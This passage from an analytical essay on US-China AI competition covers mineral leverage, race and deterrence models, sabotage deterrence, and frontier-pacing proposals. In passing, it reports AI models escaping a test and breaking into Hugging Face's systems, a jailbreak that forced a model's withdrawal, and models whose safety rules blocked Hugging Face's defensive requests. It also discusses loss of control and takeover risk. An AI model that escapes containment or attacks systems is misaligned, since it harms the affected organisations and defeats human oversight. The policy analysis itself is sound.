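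There is still little evidence for the physical loop. In Luong's example, a factory in Guangdong used AI and high-definition cameras to inspect its products, which cut repair rates by 20 percent and saved more than 1 million yuan (about $140,000) a year. This shows that AI can be useful in a factory, but not that the factory's data produced a better model or that other companies could use the data. Tang Jie of Zhipu wrote in 2025 that China's high-quality data was "fragmented and scattered" and had become a leading obstacle to better models. China's data security law also limits what companies can share.

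Luong expects the advantages to compound. As with recursive self-improvement, whether they do depends on how much each turn of the two loops adds. If twice as much factory data makes a model only slightly better, each turn will add less than the one before. Language models have generally improved only slightly when their training data doubled. With such returns, China would still gain from having many factories that use AI, but its lead would not keep growing by itself.

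Robot sales are better evidence of Chinese progress in industry. In 2024, Chinese companies for the first time supplied most of the new industrial robots installed in China, and China's share of world robot exports has more than doubled since 2020. Most of this growth came from ordinary industrial robots, which do not depend on the newest AI models. The growth supports Ding's emphasis on broad skills and Kahl's prediction that China will lead in machines, but it is little evidence for or against Luong's loops.

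### The power each side already has

Some of China's strongest power over the AI industry comes from refining minerals, not from being first in AI. It is the leading refiner of 19 of the 20 minerals that Rhodium Group counts as critical. Almost every electronic product contains small amounts of these minerals, and companies cannot ship the products without them.

For example, motors in robots, electric cars and chipmaking machines use strong magnets that usually contain a little dysprosium or terbium, and China refines nearly all of the world's supply of both metals. In October 2025, China announced that foreign companies would need its permission to trade magnets, or products containing them, if dysprosium or terbium from China made up as little as 0.1 percent of the contents. It then postponed the rule for a year as part of a trade truce with the United States. Rhodium Group doubts that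 China could enforce such a rule everywhere, but Chinese officials could pick a few companies and refuse them licences.

China can also slow the construction of data centers by restricting exports of germanium, a metal used in the glass cores of fiber-optic cables. A rack of AI chips can need dozens of times more of this cable than an ordinary rack of servers. China produces about 79 percent of the world's germanium and began restricting exports in 2023, partly in response to American chip controls.

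New mines can't replace this supply quickly, because a rare earth mine outside China takes about eight years to develop on average, according to International Energy Agency figures cited by Rhodium Group. But China's threats give other countries a reason to start mining, so China weakens its long-term position each time it uses this power.

China also accounted for 47 percent of the world's smartphone exports and 67 percent of its laptop and tablet exports in 2023. Humanoid robots depend even more on Chinese parts. Morgan Stanley estimated that replacing all the Chinese parts in Tesla's second-generation Optimus robot would raise its cost from $46,000 to $131,000. An American company could therefore have the best AI for controlling robots and still need Chinese parts to sell its robots at a competitive price.

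The United States and its allies have power over China through advanced chips and the machines that make them, similar to the power China has through mineral processing. But China controls most of its mineral processing alone, while the United States shares its power over chips with the Netherlands, Japan, Taiwan and others, who may not always agree on how to use it.

Smaller countries already have reason to worry about relying on American AI. In 2026, an export control order forced Anthropic to shut down Claude Fable 5 a few days after its launch, after somebody found a way around its safety limits. Users around the world suddenly lost access. Rhodium Group says this strengthened calls for countries to have AI that nobody can take away.

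Hugging Face had a similar problem when OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into its systems. It first tried using the best American models to respond, but their safety rules blocked its requests. It then ran Zhipu's GLM-5.2 on its own computers to contain the attack.

*The AI Balance of Power*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, warns that technology companies could also cut weaker states off from data, computing power or models during a dispute. Open-weight models reduce this danger but don't remove it. A country can download a Chinese model for free but still needs chips to run it, and only the United States can now supply those on a large scale. Washington has made some trade deals conditional on the other country following its export controls, which discourages the use of Huawei's chips. A middle power can easily end up relying on China for its models and devices and on America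 for its computing power.

Being first has made the clearest difference so far in cybersecurity. When Anthropic's Mythos model could find software flaws that no Chinese model could, Zhou Hongyi, head of the Chinese security company 360, called the situation "one-way transparency", because Americans could look for weak points in Chinese systems and China could not do the same in return. Zhou's company sells protection against such attacks, but the worry is reasonable. The advantage lasted about five months, until the Chinese model GLM-5.3 appeared. A government could do a lot of spying or sabotage in that time, especially if it left hidden ways to get back into the systems.

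This was far from a decisive advantage in Bostrom's sense. Finding flaws in computer networks does not remove an opponent's nuclear missiles, and there is no public evidence that Mythos changed what either country's armed forces could do in a war. Rhodium Group expects similar jumps in biology, chemistry and materials science, because Mythos's cyber skills came from general improvement rather than special training. If several such jumps came at once, a lead of a few months would be worth more.

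### Scenarios for 2035

Rhodium Group describes two possible futures, "Winning" and "Game Over", and stresses that neither is a prediction. In both, the United States leads in frontier models today, and the outcome depends mostly on how it treats its partners and how widely each side's technology spreads.

In "Winning", the United States and its partners create a large shared market for trusted AI equipment. They adopt common security rules that keep Chinese suppliers out of critical networks, and buy minerals together so new mines can survive Chinese price cuts. If China cuts off supplies to one member, all of them raise tariffs at once. By 2035 they depend much less on China and negotiate with Beijing from a stronger position, including on limits for AI that can carry out cyberattacks.

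In "Game Over", the US government assumes that the best models will win the world's markets by themselves. It angers its partners with tariffs and threats, then trades export controls for Chinese minerals. China sells cheap packages of mobile networks, devices and AI to much of the world. By 2035, China can make its own advanced chipmaking machines, and several countries have sped up nuclear weapons programmes because they no longer trust American protection.

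The scenarios show how a country could have the best models and still lose influence, but not how likely this is, because Rhodium Group gives no probabilities. It also changes many things at once. In "Game Over", America has worse relations with its allies, slower energy reform and weaker export controls, so a reader can't tell which does the most damage. Both scenarios also assume that AI spreads gradually through the physical economy. Rhodium Group mentions recursive self-improvement only as something to watch, but a sudden jump in capability could make either scenario out of date well before 2035.

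Other experts draw different lessons for foreign policy. CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy* argues that AI favours American restraint. It recommends fewer military commitments and more economic networks linking countries, companies and state investment funds that can pay for data centers. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, worries more about the military side. He sees two barely controlled races, one among a few companies and the other between two superpowers, and little sign of an agreement to limit AI weapons.

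Events in Taiwan could change the balance of power faster than any AI model. TSMC makes Nvidia's best chips there, and Rhodium Group sees an elevated risk of serious Chinese pressure on the island, short of war, while Trump is president. If Beijing gained control over Taiwan's chip exports, the United States could lose much of its advantage in computing power even if no Chinese lab had overtaken an American one.

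## What happens when both sides speed up?

The case for spending more rests on the assumptions that the rival cannot match the spending and that the gain outweighs the risks of haste. Both depend on how the rival reacts. If China answers an American increase with one of its own, both countries may spend more and have less time to make their AI safe, without changing their odds of being first.

### The security dilemma

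A *security dilemma* arises when a country cannot make itself safer without making another country feel less safe. The second country arms in response, the first takes this as proof of a threat, and both can end up worse off even if neither wanted to attack. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) attributes this kind of competition to the lack of any authority above states that could protect them, rather than to a desire for dominance.

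AI makes the dilemma worse because the same data center can run a chatbot, search for software flaws or train the next frontier model, and a foreign government cannot easily tell which it is doing. Beijing also has to guess whether Washington restricts chip sales to prevent a military threat or to hold back the Chinese economy. Rendall and colleagues add that a country might enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had already broken into its computer systems. Both governments could then go to war expecting to win.

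If both countries mainly want security, either can reassure the other by holding back. But if one wants to dominate regardless, its rival's restraint only helps it. So whether China is racing, which is disputed, affects how America should behave as well as who would win.

### A contest in which both sides pay

Economists study this kind of rivalry with a simple model called a Tullock contest, after the economist Gordon Tullock. Two countries, A and B, compete for one prize, and each country's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending:

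A's chance = A's spending ÷ (A's spending + B's spending).

Each country tries to maximise its expected gain, which is its chance of winning times the value of the prize, *V*, minus what it spends. If both value the prize equally, each ends up spending *V*/4, or $250 billion for a prize worth $1 trillion. At that point, spending another $1 billion would raise a country's chance of winning by about 0.1 percentage points, which is worth $1 billion, so neither country gains by spending more.

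The table shows what happens at other levels of spending, in billions of dollars.

| A spends | B spends | A's chance | A's expected gain | B's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 | 125 | 50% | 375 | 375 |
| 250 | 250 | 50% | 250 | 250 |
| 125 | 250 | 33% | 208 | 417 |
| 500 | 250 | 67% | 167 | 83 |
| 500 | 500 | 50% | 0 | 0 |

A country that cuts its spending alone ends up worse off, which supports the argument for keeping up with a rival. If both countries halve their spending from $250 billion, their odds stay the same and each saves $125 billion. But either could then gain about $42 billion by returning to $250 billion alone, so they would need a way to check each other's spending. A country that doubles its spending to $500 billion improves its odds but loses money overall, even if its rival doesn't react.

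Now suppose that A values the prize at $2 trillion and B still values it at $1 trillion. A spends $444 billion, B spends $222 billion, and A wins two times in three. Outspending a rival can make sense for a country that has more to gain. But A keeps this advantage only while B values the prize less. If B concludes from A's speeches and budgets that the prize is worth $2 trillion, both spend $500 billion and the odds are even again. A's expected gain falls from $889 billion to $500 billion.

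The United States is investing about $581 billion in AI in 2026, and Chinese companies about $139 billion. If each side's chance of winning equaled its share of that spending, the United States would have an 81 percent chance. Doubling its spending would raise that to 89 percent if China did nothing. The extra spending would be worthwhile only if being first were worth at least $6.7 trillion more than being second. If China doubled its spending too, the US chance would return to 81 percent.

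These figures are only an illustration. The model treats all the money as lost, although data centers also earn income, and it treats each country as a single spender. It also leaves out accidents.

### Does a lead make the leader more careful?

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled a race in which a team can get ahead by taking fewer precautions. They describe each team with three numbers:

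- **Capability** is how good the team is at building AI.
- **Safety** runs from 0, for no precautions, to 1, for complete precautions. It is also the probability that the team's AI works as intended instead of causing a disaster.
- **Enmity**, *e*, is how much a team minds a rival's success. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. If *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

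A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. Only the winner's safety matters, because only the winner's AI can cause the disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability, *e* is 0.5, and the leader is ahead by 0.2. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, the follower can win only by choosing a level below 0.2, and winning that way is worth less than 0.2 to it. If the follower lets the leader win, the leader has a 0.4 chance of a success that the follower values at 0.5, so this option is worth 0.2 to the follower. The follower therefore has no reason to lower its safety level to win.

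A more careful leader would lose the race. If it chose 0.5, the follower could win with a safety level just under 0.3, which is better than the 0.25 it would get by standing back. In general, a leader that is ahead by *D* chooses

safety = *D*/*e*, up to a maximum of 1.

| Lead (*D*) | Enmity (*e*) | Leader's safety | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 20% |
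| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 20% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |

A wider lead makes the leader safer, but matched spending does not widen the lead. If extra money raises the leader's capability from 0.7 to 0.9 while the follower stays at 0.5, the lead doubles and the risk falls from 60 to 20 percent. If the follower then spends enough to reach 0.7, the lead returns to 0.2 and the risk to 60 percent, so both sides have paid for more capable AI without becoming safer. Halving the enmity would have reduced the risk as much as doubling the lead did.

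**More teams and more information.** Armstrong and colleagues also worked out the average risk when each team's capability is random. The table applies their formulas to capabilities between 0 and 1, with *e* set to 0.5.

| What each team knows | Risk with two teams | Risk with five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

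More teams make the race more dangerous in all three cases, although the effect can reverse when skill matters much more than risk-taking and teams know only their own capability. The United States has several frontier developers and China has many competitive ones, so a race between the two countries may be closer to the five-team column. A government could make the race safer, without spending more than its rival, by getting companies to merge or work together.

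Teams are safest when they know neither their own capability nor their rivals', because a team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a leader that sees a close rival has a reason to cut corners. But in this example, two teams that know only their own capability become safer when they learn each other's, although the same information can make them less safe when enmity is higher.

Real developers already know a good deal about their own models and something about their rivals', so complete ignorance isn't possible. They don't always have to choose between safety and speed, since customers avoid models that behave badly. The theoretical model also assumes that a leader uses its entire lead for safety, but a real leader might use it to earn more money or get further ahead.

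### Would rational rivals hold back?

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) start from the beliefs of people who favour racing. They assume that the first country to build superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability at nearly all mental work, would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and want above all to survive. From this they conclude that racing is extremely dangerous, for three reasons.

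A race could lead to war. A rival that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent has reason to attack before the project is finished, perhaps with cyberattacks or a limited strike. The project would be hard to keep secret because its data centers are so large. A rival whose spies can steal the work can keep up, so keeping them out gives it more reason to use force. The rival might wait if it thought it could win the race itself, but then the race would be close and the leader would have no time to spare for safety.

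AI strong enough to defeat a great power's armed forces would also be strong enough to threaten the country that built it, if that country lost control of it. It would probably have to improve very quickly to gain such an advantage, which would leave little time to develop ways of controlling it.

**Concentration of power.** The few people who controlled a superintelligence would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies, which would make a coup easier. An American victory could therefore destroy the democracy it was meant to protect.

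Katzke and Futerman conclude that rivals face a *trust dilemma*, in which each prefers to hold back as long as the other does. The table shows the payoffs to one country in their example.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Country holds back | 10 | 0 |
| Country races | 2 | 1 |

If the rival holds back with probability *q*, holding back is worth 10*q* and racing is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*). Holding back is better whenever *q* is more than 1/9, or about 11 percent. Even imperfect inspections could give a country that much confidence that its rival will hold back.

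The result depends heavily on the table's value of 2 for winning alone. If that value were 12, a country would do better by racing no matter what its rival did. This would be a prisoner's dilemma, in which both race even though both would be better off holding back. People who expect a winner to keep control of its AI and avoid war would choose the higher number.

Another of Katzke and Futerman's examples, which also uses hypothetical numbers, requires far more trust. The United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if America doesn't. Since the example counts a Chinese superintelligence as no better than a loss of control, America goes ahead. It would hold back only if it were at least 90 percent sure that China would too. The threshold is so much higher partly because the example leaves out war and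 the danger to democracy.

Katzke and Futerman doubt that countries could agree on arms control for AI in general, because inspectors would struggle to separate civilian from military uses and might learn military secrets. They think a superintelligence project would be easier to monitor, because satellites could see its enormous data centers, and auditors, whistleblowers and monitoring built into chips could supply more evidence.

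This argument was more persuasive in 2024 than it is now. Companies already use huge data centers for ordinary AI, so a large building is no longer much of a clue. Katzke and Futerman acknowledged that more efficient methods, or training spread over many sites, would make inspection harder. But they see a lack of political will as a bigger obstacle than technology. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues are also hopeful. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), they argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

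### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang do not expect governments to trust one another. They propose a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, named after the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction. If one country tries to gain dominance through AI, its rivals sabotage the project before it succeeds. Each country knows this, so none has much reason to try.

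A rival would first spy on the project. It could then secretly damage training runs, attack the data center's cooling or power supply, and as a last resort bomb the building. Hendrycks and colleagues think defence would be impractical. Building a data center deep underground could take three to five times as long as usual and raise the cost to several hundred billion dollars, and hackers or insiders could still attack it.

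"Superintelligence Strategy" rejects a voluntary moratorium because armed forces want the abilities that would trigger it and because nobody could verify it. It also rejects a Manhattan Project for superintelligence, since China could detect the project by satellite and would not wait for America to finish. This position is notable because Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who co-wrote the paper, had both pushed for more Pentagon spending on AI.

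If they are right, any amount spent on a crash programme could be wasted, because a rival could disable the project. They still favour spending on domestic chip factories, which would make the country less dependent on Taiwan.

Hendrycks and colleagues also worry that officials in an AI race might accept a 10 percent or higher chance of losing control if the alternative were falling behind. By comparison, before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable chance of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million.

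Sabotage may be too unreliable to deter anyone. Rendall and colleagues say it is unclear whether cyberattacks could stop a determined project, and they find it hard to imagine China or America attacking a nuclear power over seemingly harmless research. They think a government might take that risk if it saw the other side's AI improving explosively. By then it could be too late to stop the project, and an attack could start the war that deterrence is supposed to prevent.

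MAIM also needs a clear line between acceptable and threatening projects, which is hard to draw when AI's share of AI research is growing month by month. If the line is too low, countries may attack ordinary business, and if it is too high, they may notice a threatening project only after it has succeeded. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest agreed steps of escalation, inspections and data centers far from cities. Governments would have to cooperate on all of this, though less closely than under a moratorium.

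### Three ways to lose a race

Rendall and colleagues argue that a country can lose an AI race by being overtaken, by starting a war or by losing control of its AI. Spending more might reduce the risk of being overtaken, but a rushed race could make war and loss of control more likely.

Their case about war does not require superintelligence. A race would speed up military use of AI and leave leaders less time to think in a crisis. Countries that feared falling behind might even let AI decide when to launch nuclear weapons. The Soviet "dead hand" system for automating launch decisions is a partial precedent. Leaders might also act hastily if they merely suspected that AI could find their submarines or mobile missiles. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could defeat such methods, but leaders would have to believe that during a crisis.

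On loss of control, Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which 40 percent saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. This shows that many specialists take the danger seriously, though they have no track record of predicting events of this kind. Many forecasts from 2023 also underestimated how quickly AI's abilities would improve.

### Would restraint hand over the lead?

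People who favour racing reply that a country which slows down alone lets its rival win. Leavy (2026) makes this argument in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* and backs Trump's view that whoever wins AI wins. Both models give some support to the case against slowing down alone, because a country that cuts its spending alone reduces its chance of winning, and a leader that lets its lead shrink has less room for safety.

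Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a more careful version of the argument in 2024. He wanted the United States to build a large lead so that when AI became dangerous, it could "cash in" part of that lead by slowing down to work on safety. With such a lead, Washington could also persuade other countries to accept international rules. His argument closely matches the result in *Racing to the Precipice*, where a wider lead lets the leader take more precautions.

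Rendall and colleagues object that Aschenbrenner assumes China would not attack first, and that America could then persuade or force Beijing to accept its rules. He also assumes that an American government would want to use its lead to work on safety, but they see little sign of this in the Trump administration. The lead would also give America only months to do so, since most estimates put the best Chinese models four to eight months behind.

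The longer American developers held back, the more of their lead over Chinese developers they would lose. If the lead is seven months, a three-month American pause would still leave four months. If American developers worked at half speed and Chinese developers kept their old pace, the lead would disappear in 14 months. It might last longer in practice, because Chinese developers learn from American models and would have less to learn from. People who believe that being first matters could therefore accept a short delay before releasing a dangerous model, but not a long slowdown by one side.

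### Slowing down at home and holding back China

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), tried to get around this problem. He wrote in September that AI development had sped up sharply since the summer because AI was helping to build its successors. He was also alarmed by the OpenAI agents that escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

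Amodei wants developers to keep training models, but to take enough time to make each one safe and to let outsiders check. He thinks a pause would have achieved little in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. Now he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

His plan has three steps. First, developers would give independent evaluators the kind of access employees have, as Anthropic has begun to do. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

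*Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that, as part of the plan, Amodei also asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centers abroad. American companies could then slow down without being overtaken. But Anthropic has also written of using tighter controls to "lock in" the American lead, so Beijing is likely to see the plan as a way to keep China permanently behind. China's commerce ministry reacted with hostility.

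If controls raise the American lead from 0.2 to 0.3 in the safety model and enmity stays at 0.5, the leader's safety rises from 0.4 to 0.6. But if the controls also raise China's enmity to 0.75, safety is 0.3 ÷ 0.75, or 0.4, the same as before the controls. Whether Amodei's plan reduces the danger therefore depends partly on how much the controls increase China's enmity, which nobody has measured.

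Critics also question his motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race among AI companies and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive called for a slowdown. Anthropic would benefit from a slowdown that kept the companies in their current order. Karpf accepts that competition pushes companies to take risks, but doubts that they should be trusted to regulate themselves. Two of Anthropic's competitors, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, nevertheless responded favourably to the call.

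In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) now proposes laws that would require risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators, control the pace of frontier development, and set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He still rejects a pause, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He accepts part of the argument for racing, but thinks America can protect its lead by restricting China instead of going as fast as possible.

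### The limits OpenAI proposed

OpenAI's leaders have suggested limits on the models themselves. On November 30, 2026, Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability and raise each limit only after showing that they have adequate safeguards. They would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). They also wrote that OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its top models in September "at a real competitive cost". They named no outside body to check compliance, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026).

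OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested basing a limit on *perplexity*, a measure of a model's error in predicting text after its first stage of training. Researchers often report its logarithm, called loss. On OpenAI's test, loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and models began to solve open mathematical problems at about 0.76. Developers would agree not to go below a certain figure until they could monitor their models well enough.

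Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), which published Anthropic's own loss figures and offered to work on shared measures. He warned that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for good results. As an example, the Rupture Brief notes that in Kaplan's figures OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of capability. A limit on loss could push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous. The two companies also test their models on different private code, so their figures are not comparable.

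Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much a limit on perplexity would slow progress. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, capability rose about half as fast as it did at the overall open-weight frontier, so a limit would cut the speed of progress by half at most. The range is wide, from 35 to 75 percent of the usual speed, and Ivanov doubts that the result carries over neatly to closed models. Companies could also put more effort into other methods once they reached the limit.

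Pachocki acknowledged that publishing such figures gives competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, in a passage quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. In *Racing to the Precipice*, information of this kind can make a race safer or more dangerous, depending on how hostile the competitors are. Agreed limits would change the effect of sharing the figures, because companies would also use them to check on one another. But an agreement between OpenAI and Anthropic would not bind any Chinese developer.

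### What Trump and Xi agreed

The United States and China have begun to discuss AI. Before their dialogue in September 2026, the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank in Washington, urged them to discuss the loss of control over AI and ways to moderate the speed of development, though it did not expect a treaty. After a summit that month, the United States announced a continuing AI dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The channel could stop one country from mistaking the other's runaway AI for a deliberate attack, but it does not slow development.

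Governments could also share safety research without agreeing to slow down. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because an accidental Soviet launch would have been a disaster for Americans too. Rendall and colleagues think the same reasoning applies to methods for keeping AI under control. A country that shares them loses little if its rival uses them, and sharing them may show that it wants to avoid a race.

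Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Days before the trip, Trump's administration restricted Chinese companies' use of American chips in data centers abroad, which Rhodium Group calls the biggest technology control of his second term. Washington was in effect combining talks with China and tighter controls, as Amodei had recommended, but it was not slowing American companies down.

Trump said afterwards that he and Xi had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", but gave no details. According to Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), the Chinese account said that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) notes that no written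 statement released after the talks included that agreement. Even if both countries keep to it, the agreement would not limit how fast their companies develop AI, because it covers only military use.
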